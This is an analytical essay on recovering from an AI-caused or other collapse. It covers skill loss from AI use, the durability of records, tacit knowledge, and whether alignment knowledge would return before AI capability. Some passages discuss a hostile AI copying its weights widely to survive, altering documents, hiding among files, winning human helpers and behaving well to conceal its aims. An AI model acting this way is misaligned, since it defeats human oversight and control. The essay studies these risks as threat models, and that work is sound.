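Even if no AI stood in their way, survivors would need to know how to farm, generate power and work metal. A catastrophe that killed most people would probably kill most of those with rare skills, and a war could burn libraries too. An AI-caused collapse could leave survivors with even less knowledge, because people might have spent years letting AI do work they once did themselves, and might have kept most of their reference material on networks that had failed or that survivors were afraid to switch on.

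Even the simple farming that Rodriguez describes takes some knowledge of soils, crops and chemistry, and enough skill to build a seed drill and forge a ploughshare. Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge would survive a global collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* assumes that between 20% and 90% of technology survives a collapse, depending on the scenario, and that people forget nothing more while their society lies dormant.

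### Skills that people have handed to AI

The most discussed evidence that people lose skills by using AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years' experience. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without it.

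The drop may have other causes, because the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find, and that the two groups of patients differed. One clear difference was that the second group had a larger share of men, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas.

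*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding contested, partly because the fall in the average number of adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, did not change.

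A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
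|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Some of the beginners did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, which would help survivors.

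These doctors already had the skill, but people who learn a job with AI may never acquire it. The evidence for this is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster either. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why something does not work.

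How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the patterns in which programmers asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking for themselves, and from 24% to 39% for those in which they relied on the AI to write or repair the code. But the programmers chose their own approach, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the programmers themselves.

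*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems and then did three more without AI. For the first 12, one group had an AI assistant that already had the answers. That group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the rules for excluding people who could not do fractions had probably let more weak participants stay in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this, with a final sample of 585. The AI group then solved 71% against 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%.

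*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the same pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

The longer-term evidence is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice style suggested that AI was doing the work tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite contests, perhaps because people who had relied on AI in this way never qualified.

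*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody knows how large AI's effect on people's skills is across a whole society. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people for short periods. AI companies have records covering millions of users, but these show what people produce rather than what they have learned.

### How far this applies to farming, power and metalworking

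None of these experiments tested anyone on growing food or shaping metal. AI mostly helps with work done on a screen, not physical work such as ploughing. Smithing is largely a manual skill, and manual skills seem to last better than mental ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. Most could still fly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were or recognising a failed instrument.

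Survivors would therefore be more likely to lack the diagnostic skills of a trade, such as working out why a crop is yellowing, why a pump has lost pressure or how to restart a power station without outside electricity. This fits the programmers' poor results on debugging. This gap would matter most in power stations and factories, where operators already leave routine control to machines, and least among subsistence farmers, whose skills do not depend on AI. In rich countries, most of the loss of farming skills happened long before AI, when tractors and bought fertiliser replaced older methods.

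How much practical knowledge survived would depend heavily on when the catastrophe happened. Suppose a trade's workers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, and that from some year onwards every newcomer learns with AI and never works without it. After 20 years, only half the workers will have learned the job unaided, and after 40 years none will. If 100,000 people had a certain skill, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave about 100 of them, scattered across several continents. If AI had already halved the number, about 50 would be left.

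Most practical skills would probably survive a collapse in the next few years. That might not be true of a collapse in the 2060s, especially if companies had stopped training beginners. Survivors could relearn much of what was lost if they had time, food and something to learn from.

### How long records last without power

Records would have to fill the gaps, and the newest ways of storing them are the least durable. A solid-state drive stores data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, requires consumer drives at the end of their rated life to hold data without power for a year at 30°C, and data-centre drives to hold it for three months at 40°C. Lightly used drives hold data much longer.

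| Medium | Approximate life without power | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | One year to a decade or more, depending on wear and heat | A working computer |
| Hard disk | One or two decades, after which the moving parts may seize | A working computer |
| Magnetic tape | Up to 30 years in cool, dry storage | A rare type of drive |
| Acidic paper, common from about 1850 to the 1980s | 50 to 100 years before it turns brittle | Eyesight |
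| Acid-free paper | Several centuries | Eyesight |
| Silver microfilm on polyester | About 500 years in controlled conditions | A light and a lens |

These are rough figures for ordinary conditions or for good archives. A flooded basement would ruin paper in weeks. Film lasts longer in the cold, and in 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on film in a disused mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The makers expect the film to last 500 to 1,000 years, and each reel carries a readable guide to decoding the rest. Survivors in New Zealand would struggle to reach it, and hungry people would have more urgent needs than code.

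A common reply is that no device has to last, because digital copies are almost free and people can keep moving the data to newer machines. Suppose they keep three copies on separate devices, each with a 10% chance of failing within five years, and replace the failures every five years. If failures are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.1% in each five-year period and about 2% over a century.

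Survivors could preserve data by copying it only while they had working devices to copy it to. They could scavenge millions of drives at first, but after a few decades even most of the unused ones would have decayed, and making new ones takes an advanced industry. Copying would probably preserve the data through a setback of 20 or 30 years but not through one of several centuries.

Copying digital manuals would also be risky after an AI takeover. A hidden AI could be among the files, and moving data between machines might preserve it. A hostile AI might also have altered documents, and survivors would struggle to tell which ones. They could check a few against older books, and they would have to trust paper from before the catastrophe more than digital files.

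Printing would solve both problems if people did it early enough. The English Wikipedia has about five billion words, or ten million pages at 500 words a page. Printing all of it on one office printer, running non-stop at 30 pages a minute, would take about 230 days, 10,000 reams of paper printed on both sides, and roughly 4,000 toner cartridges. A town could not manage that, but it could print the few thousand pages on farming, medicine and engineering it was most likely to need. Public libraries already hold much of this, though many of their older books are on acidic paper.

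### What nobody wrote down

Good records are sometimes not enough, because people know more than they write down. This tacit knowledge includes how a weld should feel and the habits of a workshop. Losing it can be expensive, as the United States learned with a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989, and the government needed more when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the W76 warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

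Engineers built a new plant and followed the process as well as they could, but the product was not good enough. They eventually traced the problem to a raw material that suppliers now cleaned more thoroughly, which removed a substance that had produced an impurity Fogbank needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete notes would have left it out. The Accountability Office put the extra cost at nearly $70 million and the delay at a year or more.

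America forgot how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, in about a decade of peace and prosperity. It recovered the knowledge only because it still had laboratories, some experienced workers to question and plenty of money. Survivors would have none of these advantages. But Fogbank had to meet extremely strict requirements, whereas a plough or a brick kiln still works when it is made imperfectly, and a smith who makes a bad plough finds out the same day and can try again. The loss of tacit knowledge would be a minor obstacle to rebuilding nineteenth-century industry and a serious one to rebuilding chip factories, which depend on thousands of details that nobody has noticed.

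### Whether small populations forget

A skill also needs enough people to pass it on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost skills because there were too few of them. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its population of perhaps 4,000 had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that both practices had largely ended by about 3,500 years ago.

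In Henrich's model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills, and copies vary by an amount β, so a few learners surpass their teacher. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

In a larger group, it is more likely that someone will do unusually well and give the next generation a better model to copy. Skill holds steady when the group has

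N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

members, and below that size it declines. With α/β at 7, the group needs about 600 people. At 9 it needs about 4,500, and at 12 about 91,000.

Contact between survivors would therefore matter as much as their number. Eight million people who all learned from one another could maintain any skill with α/β up to 16.5. If they lived in 800 isolated groups of 10,000, the limit would be 9.8, and skills between those two limits would slowly decline in every group. Trade and travel would help preserve knowledge even if the survivors had little to sell.

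Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends mostly on how risky their environment is, and that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. They may have given up fish because seals and other game supplied more fat for less effort. Some of the tools they lacked, such as shell fish hooks, seem to have spread in south-eastern Australia long after the island was cut off, so the Tasmanians could not have lost them. In support of Henrich, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island societies in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, but they compared only ten societies.

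Henrich's model also leaves out writing, which would let survivors copy from people who died long ago. A good manual would make skills easier to copy, lowering the model's α. Advanced skills would be at risk on either account. Henrich's model implies that small groups would lose them by copying badly, while his critics argue that people drop skills they don't need, and a farming village doesn't need someone who can etch silicon. The critics' account is more encouraging about farming and metalwork, since people would use those skills every day.

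### AI models as teachers

Survivors of an AI catastrophe might be able to look things up using AI models left on their computers. Anyone can download the weights of many models and run them without an internet connection. A small model with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about four gigabytes, less than many films, and runs on a good laptop. The laptop draws about 60 watts, so one 400-watt solar panel and a battery would keep it running. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and needs an eight-chip server, which uses about 180 times as much power as the laptop.

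A language model running on a laptop could answer questions in ordinary language, translate foreign manuals and adapt instructions to the materials at hand, which a book cannot do. But laptops fail, and survivors could not make more. One machine might last a community 10 or 20 years, and a stock of spares might last longer, so the community would do best to use that time to train people and write down what they learn.

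Small models also give false answers, fluently and without warning. An engineer today can check a doubtful answer, but a village with no doctor might act on a wrong dosage. A model cannot supply knowledge that nobody wrote down, so it would have been no better than the archive at explaining Fogbank.

Experiments on learning suggest that survivors with an AI model on a laptop would learn more by asking it for hints than for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had worked without AI. They also cite a study in which secondary-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 scored lower when they later worked unaided. A version designed to guide students without giving away the answers reduced the harm. A community that asked its laptop only for answers could run its pumps for ten years without anyone learning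 how they worked.

Many survivors might refuse to run a model at all. After a disaster that people caused, they would probably object on moral or religious grounds. After a takeover they would also have practical reasons, since nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably from its weights, and a file labelled as a harmless old model might be something else. Publishers often release a file with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters it. Survivors with a printed list of hashes from before the catastrophe could check whether their copy had been altered, which would be a partial safeguard. Keeping the laptop off every network would limit the model to producing text, but that would not reassure people who had just fought an AI that won human helpers by talking to them.

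## Whether AI capability would return before the means to align it

Survivors could relearn most trades by trial and error, because the faults in something like a bad plough are obvious at once. Misalignment in a powerful AI might go unnoticed, since the AI could still do its work well. A rebuilt civilisation would therefore need to know how to align AI by the time it could build a dangerous one.

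### Why the gap matters more than the total loss

In the best case described in MacAskill's draft on reruns, survivors keep a reasonably complete understanding of how to align advanced AI, and perhaps copies of aligned systems. In the worst case, they lose almost all of this and face the original problem again on a poorer planet. He thinks the outcome will probably be closer to the worst case unless people prepare for it.

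In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing how much alignment knowledge people lose with how much general AI knowledge they lose. On that view, losing all the safety work while still knowing exactly how to build powerful AI would be worse than losing everything.

Let C be the number of years after the collapse until people can build a dangerous system again, and let A be the number of years until they can align one. The gap

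G = A − C

is how long they would have to hold back from building it. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment would have arrived 20 years after dangerous AI if nothing had gone wrong. If the collapse delays both by 150 years, A is 170, C is 150 and the gap is still 20 years. If the recipe survives and C falls to 100, the gap grows to 70. If the safety work survives instead and A falls to 130, alignment arrives 20 years early.

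Cotton-Barratt then suggested that keeping the recipe might help after all. If a shortage of computing power were the main thing holding AI back, people who knew the recipe could train small, weak models long before they had enough computing power to train a dangerous one, and could use the weak models for alignment research. People without the recipe might fill the world with powerful chips for other purposes and then discover how to train AI on them, leaving hardly any time between the first weak model and a dangerous one. Whether the recipe helps or harms therefore depends partly on how soon chips return.

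### What people need to build AI

To train a language model, developers have it predict the next word in a piece of text and measure its error, L. They then move each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × (dL/dw)

where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this an enormous number of times turns random numbers into a working model. One commenter on MacAskill's draft thought the most important insights of this kind would fit into a small book, if readers were prepared to do a lot of tedious work to implement them. That is plausible. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, has only about 600 lines of code, although it relies on much larger software libraries that survivors would have to find or rewrite.

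Weights take up far more room than the recipe. A trillion-weight model is 500 gigabytes, which would fill about 330 million pages if printed as ordinary characters at about 1,500 bytes a page. It would fit on about five reels of the archival film GitHub stored in Svalbard, but survivors would have to build a scanner and a computer to read them. The recipe could survive for several centuries on a single bookshelf, while a finished model would probably last only if people kept copying it.

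| Ingredient | After 10 to 20 years | After a century or more |
|---|---|---|
| Core algorithms | In books, files and living memory | In whatever books survive |
| Weights | On many disks | Probably gone, unless people kept copying them |
| Existing chips | 15–39% still working, if 9% fail each year | About 8 in every 100,000 |
| Chip factories | Idle or damaged, without suppliers | Ruins |
| Electricity | Some dams, panels and small generators | Rebuilt early in any recovery |
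| Training text | On disks and in libraries | In libraries |

Text and electricity would be minor obstacles at first. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion word fragments, roughly the text of two million books, and the largest national libraries hold several times that many books. Training it took about 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 26 of the converted windmills that Rodriguez mentions would generate in a year. Later models needed far more of both. Even so, chips would take the longest to replace.

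### How long chips would take to return

If the rest of the industry is intact, a new chip factory takes a few years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

A country that starts with little industry of its own but can buy foreign machines and designs needs longer. South Korea's Samsung moved into advanced memory chips in 1983 with American and Japanese technology, and led the world market about ten years later. Taiwan licensed its first chip-making process from the American company RCA in 1976, but the Taiwanese company TSMC overtook Intel in the most advanced chips only around 2018.

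Survivors of a global collapse would have nobody to buy chips from, so the original development of chips may be a closer guide to how long rebuilding would take. A setback of 100 years from 2026 would return people to the technology of 1926, when radios used vacuum tubes. The first transistor came 21 years later. It took another 24 years to reach Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, and a further 51 to reach Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion.

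Survivors could skip many dead ends. The commenter who proposed the small book guessed that people would recover from a 100-year setback in less than a century. But chipmaking depends on the kind of undocumented detail that made Fogbank hard to reproduce. It also needs a large economy. A leading factory costs roughly $20 billion, or about 0.02% of what the world now produces in a year. In an economy one-hundredth the size, one factory would take nearly 2% of yearly output, not counting the plants that supply it.

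A reasonable guess for a society starting from 1926 might be 50 to 150 years, but no measurement supports either end of that range. People who had fallen back to farming villages would first need centuries to regrow their population and rebuild an industrial base.

People rebuilding civilisation might not need today's best chips to train some kind of AI. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations. The world's fastest supercomputer in 1997 did about a trillion a second, so it would have needed about 10,000 years. But Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better training methods were halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, methods six years newer than GPT-3's would need about 500 times less computing, and 20 of the 1997 supercomputers could train a model as good as GPT-3 in a year on about 17 megawatts,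 the output of a small dam. This calculation is optimistic, because the newer methods suit modern chips, which have far more memory.

GPT-3 could write fluent text but was far from capable of taking over, and the largest training runs since have used more than a thousand times as much computing. Survivors who had the recipe for training such models might therefore have weak language models when their chips reached the level of the late 1990s, and dangerous ones only when their chips were much better. If hardware improved at its original speed, they would have perhaps two decades between the two to experiment. In our own history, only six years separated GPT-3 from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

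Those figures support Cotton-Barratt's second idea more than his first. But rivals who knew what chips were for might invest heavily in them from the start and shorten the two decades, and lessons from weak models might not apply to strong ones.

### Whether people could uninvent AI

If chips took a century or more to return, nobody alive would have trained a model or worked in an advanced chip factory. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. They conclude that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing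 them than copying them.

The Manhattan Project's physicists made a similar mistake about how much was left to learn. They thought the hard part would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. The two sociologists recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

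Britain's bomb programme fits the argument. Although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain took more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, while the Manhattan Project took about three. The comparison is loose, because Britain spent much less and had to build its own reactors.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that undermines the argument while any weights survive. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy in documents or computer files. A model's weights fit that definition. Someone who inherits the drawings of a bomb still has to build it, whereas the weights are a finished product that anyone with a working server can run without the designers.

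Without the weights, rebuilding AI looks more like building a nuclear weapon. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a nuclear programme needs: enriched uranium or plutonium, several kinds of specialist, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Advanced chips are comparable to the uranium, because they are scarce and only a large industry can produce them. Training also requires some unwritten skill, such as recognising early that an expensive run is going wrong. But code does the same thing whoever runs it, so a printed program would preserve more of its author's knowledge than a drawing of a bomb does.

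People also have little reason to learn bomb design unless they want bombs, whereas a rebuilt society would want chips for accounting, telephones, medicine and machine control. It would recreate most of what AI needs without anyone deciding to build AI. Only the training method would then be left to rediscover, and researchers first worked that out when computers were far weaker. AI would probably be reinvented not long after chips.

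Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lost know-how as only one part of permanent disarmament. He argues that a country has to unmake its whole weapons complex, including its materials, skills, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons, and that it needs new forms of governance. A collapse could destroy the materials, skills and institutions of AI within a few years, but survivors would have to create and maintain the governance themselves.

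### Whether alignment knowledge would last

MacAskill gives three reasons to expect survivors to lose what people now know about alignment. Most of it exists only in digital form, on devices that decay. Even if a disk survives, reading and running its contents requires compatible, working hardware, drivers, operating systems and compilers, and some high-end systems will not run until they contact a licensing server. Finally, much of the knowledge is in the memories of a few researchers and engineers, who know which training methods worked, how to interpret odd behaviour and why some projects failed.

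Decaying disks and missing software would hinder capability research as much as alignment research, so they would add to the total loss without obviously widening the gap between the two. The small number of alignment experts would widen it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 100,000 people who can train large models. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people at random would leave about 100 people who could train models and, on average, one alignment researcher, with a 37% chance that no alignment researcher survived. MacAskill contrasts this small group with the large numbers of people who understand farming and improvised power.

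Trial and error would also rebuild capability faster than alignment, even if survivors began with equal knowledge of both. Someone relearning how to train models can tell whether each experiment worked by checking whether the error fell. Alignment researchers have no equally clear signal, because a model that behaves well in every test might still behave differently when it has more power or when nobody is watching.

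Peter Salib, another commenter on the draft, distinguishes retaining alignment methods from rediscovering them, and is more hopeful about rediscovery. Many current alignment methods are similar to the methods that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for outputs that score well. Developers use it to improve a model's problem-solving and also to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People who had worked out how to build a capable system might be quite likely to work out how to align it.

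Salib says it is uncertain whether today's methods will work on a superintelligence, and that rediscovery looks more likely the easier alignment is. His argument is therefore much stronger after a disaster people caused (b) than after a defeated takeover (a). A war against a misaligned AI would probably mean that its developers had used methods like these and that the methods had failed. Later generations might rediscover them on schedule and make the same mistake. Survivors would have no solution to alignment to recover, because nobody had found one, and could inherit only partial results and a record of what went wrong.

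MacAskill proposes writing "alignment textbooks for the dark age" and storing them on paper, microfilm or etched metal in several places. One reader asked whether someone should print out a stack of AI safety papers, though he or she suspected it was a dumb idea, and MacAskill replied that it would cost very little and might be very valuable. Another reader had already made a similar downloadable archive but had not updated it for a couple of years. The commenter with the small book found it hard to imagine a civilisation floundering because it lacked our insights into recovering technology or aligning AI.

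The contents of such an archive would matter more than its size. A paper that explains how to make a model follow instructions also explains how to make it useful, so it could speed up dangerous AI as well as alignment. Accounts of failures and misleading tests would be less help to someone who only wanted a powerful system. But the investors Matt Putz expects to comb through old records would tend to neglect these accounts, because they would mainly be looking for what had made money.

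### Restarting a saved system

After a setback of only 10 or 20 years, people might not need to rebuild anything. Many disks would still be readable, and some of the chips would still work. Since one eight-chip server can run a large model, powerful AI could return as soon as somebody repaired a server and powered it from a small hydroelectric dam. In this case, C in the formula above is close to zero.

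Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, regards saved AI systems as a source of hope. He thinks survivors who tried hard to preserve a superintelligence's weights would very likely succeed. For the first couple of decades, it could advise them while running on existing hardware. They could copy its weights from solid-state drives to hard disks, and later to a longer-lasting medium, and work out the least chip maintenance or production needed to keep a few systems running indefinitely.

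MacAskill thinks there is very little chance that a future civilisation could simply switch an old aligned system back on. He has in mind people returning to abandoned server rooms after the grid has been down for decades, whereas Davidson assumes that somebody looks after the machines from the beginning. Both could be right about the cases they describe. Which case applies depends on whether at least one community has electricity, spare parts and technicians throughout, and a community short of food might not spare them for a computer.

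OscarD suggested, in reply to Cotton-Barratt, that a setback should count as catastrophic if it destroys every aligned superintelligence, however many years of technology are lost. By that test, a society that lost only ten years could face the whole alignment problem again, while one that lost a century of industry could avoid a repeat of the catastrophe if it saved one trustworthy system and could run it.

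All of this assumes that the saved system was aligned. Davidson does not discuss what happens if it was not, so the rest of this argument is inference. After a defeated takeover, the weights on survivors' disks might be those of the AI that attacked them. Those weights might be the easiest to find, because an AI trying to survive would have copied itself to as many machines as it could, while the weights of loyal systems were kept in a few data centres, which were obvious targets. Running those weights could bring the catastrophe back without a new AI race, a chip industry or any research.

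People would have strong reasons to take the risk. The system could diagnose illnesses and show them how to repair a turbine, and a neighbouring town might start its own copy first. Suppose that n communities each have a copy and the means to run it, and that each has a probability x of restarting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within t years is

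1 − (1 − x)^(n × t)

If each of 100 communities has an independent 1% chance of a restart each year, the chance of at least one restart within ten years is more than 99.99%. Even at 0.01% a year, it is about 10%.

One restarted copy would be far weaker than the original. If the AI had fought the war with 100,000 chips, a single server would have one part in 12,500 of that computing power. The copy could give honest and useful advice for years, because it would want people to rebuild power stations and chip factories anyway. They could therefore learn little about its aims from its good behaviour.

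Survivors could reduce the danger by running only older, weaker models from before the catastrophe, if they could identify them. Destroying every copy of the failed system would be safer still, but nobody could be sure of having found them all, and the best evidence of what had gone wrong would be lost. Researchers who wanted to understand the failure would need to examine the system's weights, perhaps on an isolated machine, with strict limits on who could read its output. A few trained people might manage that, but it would be much harder to stop everyone else who found a copy from asking it for help.

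## What a first failure says about the odds of a second

Survivors who restarted an old AI or trained a new one would know how the first attempt ended, which is evidence nobody has today. MacAskill's formula doesn't use this evidence, and the comments beneath his draft explain when it should.

### Chance and ignorance

A commenter who posts as Simon compared two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Before the first toss, each has a 50% chance of landing tails. If both land heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of tails next time, but the other coin cannot land tails.

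Simon thought alignment might be like the trick coin. Perhaps developers can align any AI by brute force if they have enough data, but people don't know yet whether that is true. If it is, a civilisation that has aligned a superintelligence once can do it again, so rebuilding AI after a setback would add no alignment risk. Only risks that depend on chance would return.

Ord called this "a key point" in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, but added that people are often unsure which of several levels of risk they face, and that the outcome at each level still depends partly on chance. Surviving once therefore lowers their estimate of the risk next time only to the extent that their uncertainty comes from not knowing the level of risk, rather than from chance.

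Success at alignment probably depends partly on fixed facts and partly on circumstances that would not repeat. Whether a training method gives an AI the intended goals is a fact about the method, so the answer would be the same in 2030 and 2430. But success might also depend on circumstances specific to one attempt. Another reader's examples were lucky timing, models that happened to be unusually easy to align, and particular public attitudes.

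MacAskill agreed with Simon that alignment risk should be lower on a rerun than on the first run, but argued that the same reasoning reduces the value of working on alignment today. If alignment is nearly certain either to fail or to succeed whatever anyone does, effort makes little difference now or later. He also thought that engineered pandemics depend more on chance than alignment does, and so are a comparatively bigger worry on a rerun. Another commenter objected that a world where AI is safe whatever people do still deserves attention, because other catastrophes would then be the main threat.

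### When the first attempt fails

The discussion so far covers a setback after people have aligned AI. Neither MacAskill nor the commenters work through the case in which the first attempt fails and the survivors try again. The example below is original to this report, and its inputs are illustrative.

Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, and that a run "fails" if misaligned AI causes a permanent catastrophe or a collapse that people recover from.

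| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Credence (degree of belief) before the first run | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a run fails | 1% | 56% |
| Contribution to the chance of failure | 0.8% | 11.2% |

The chance that the first run fails is 0.8% + 11.2% = 12%. If it does fail, the probability that alignment is hard becomes

0.112 / 0.12 ≈ 93%

and the chance that a second run fails is

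0.93 × 56% + 0.07 × 1% ≈ 52%

If the first run succeeds, the probability that alignment is hard falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance of failure on a second run falls to 6.5%. In MacAskill's scenario, where a success has a 10% chance of being followed by a setback, a rerun would therefore add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of failure instead of 1.1.

Failure changes the estimate far more than success does, and the reason is general. Let m be the average chance of failure across the possibilities, and let v be the variance, a measure of how widely those possibilities differ. The estimate for the next run is

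after a failure: m + v/m

after a success: m − v/(1 − m)

Here m is 0.12 and v is 0.0484, so a failure raises the estimate by 40 percentage points and a success lowers it by 5.5. When most people already expect success, they learn little from seeing it.

The result depends on how much of the 12% comes from chance and how much from ignorance, which can't be worked out from the figure alone. Under all four beliefs below, a first run has a 12% chance of failing.

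| Belief about the risk of failure | Second run, after a success | Second run, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 12% (pure chance) | 12% | 12% |
| Equally likely to be 6% or 18% | 11.6% | 15% |
| 80% credence in 1%, 20% in 56% | 6.5% | 52% |
| 88% credence in 0%, 12% in 100% (pure ignorance) | 0% | 100% |

Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is today could therefore disagree widely about a second attempt. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related distinction between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Risk usually means that the odds are known, and uncertainty means that they are not. The 80% and the 56% are attempts to put numbers on uncertainty, and nobody has measured either.

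Ord ran into the same statistical problem in tests of AI agents. He first thought that an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, but later concluded that the chance falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from many different tasks cannot establish this. If some tasks are much harder than others, the agents still working after an hour will mostly be on the easier ones, so failures become rarer even though no agent has become more reliable. Researchers can separate the two explanations by running the same task many times, but nobody can rerun a civilisation, and a single outcome cannot show how much was due to luck.

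### The effect on total risk

These estimates can go into the earlier formula for collapses that AI causes, E = a + c × r, where a is the chance of permanent failure on the first run, c is the chance of a recoverable collapse, and r is the survivors' own chance of permanent failure. If a third of failures are recoverable, a is 8% and c is 4%, as before, so only r is left to fill in.

With identical runs, E was about 8.3%. After a failure, the second run has a 52% chance of failing, and two-thirds of those failures are permanent, so r is about 35%. With one rerun,

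E = 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.35 ≈ 9.4%

The rerun also has a 0.7% chance of ending in another recoverable collapse. If people kept trying after every collapse, E would be about 9.7%.

Before any catastrophe, the correction adds only about one percentage point. But survivors would face a 35% chance that their next attempt ended in permanent failure, compared with the 8% estimated by assuming identical runs.

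These totals assume that failures are equally likely to be recoverable whether alignment is easy or hard. But failures might be recoverable more often when alignment is easy, because an AI might then go wrong in a clumsy way that people can stop. If 90% of failures were recoverable when alignment was easy and only 30% when it was hard, surviving a collapse would be slightly weaker evidence that alignment is hard, and the second run would have a 46% chance of failing instead of 52%.

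### Reasons to draw a weaker conclusion

One objection is that survivors are a biased sample. The post *we live in the luckiest timeline* argues that people can learn almost nothing about existential risks from having survived them, because if they had not survived, nobody would be alive to notice. One possible reply is that survival was more likely if the danger was small, so having survived is some evidence that it was.

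Even if the objection is right, it mostly affects what people can learn from a success. Suppose that every permanent failure kills everyone, and that people compare only the outcomes that would leave somebody alive. These assumptions raise the estimated chance of failure on the next run from 6.5% to 9.2% after a success, and only slightly, to 54%, after a collapse. Survivors can observe a collapse, so they aren't missing evidence in the way that makes a string of successes misleading.

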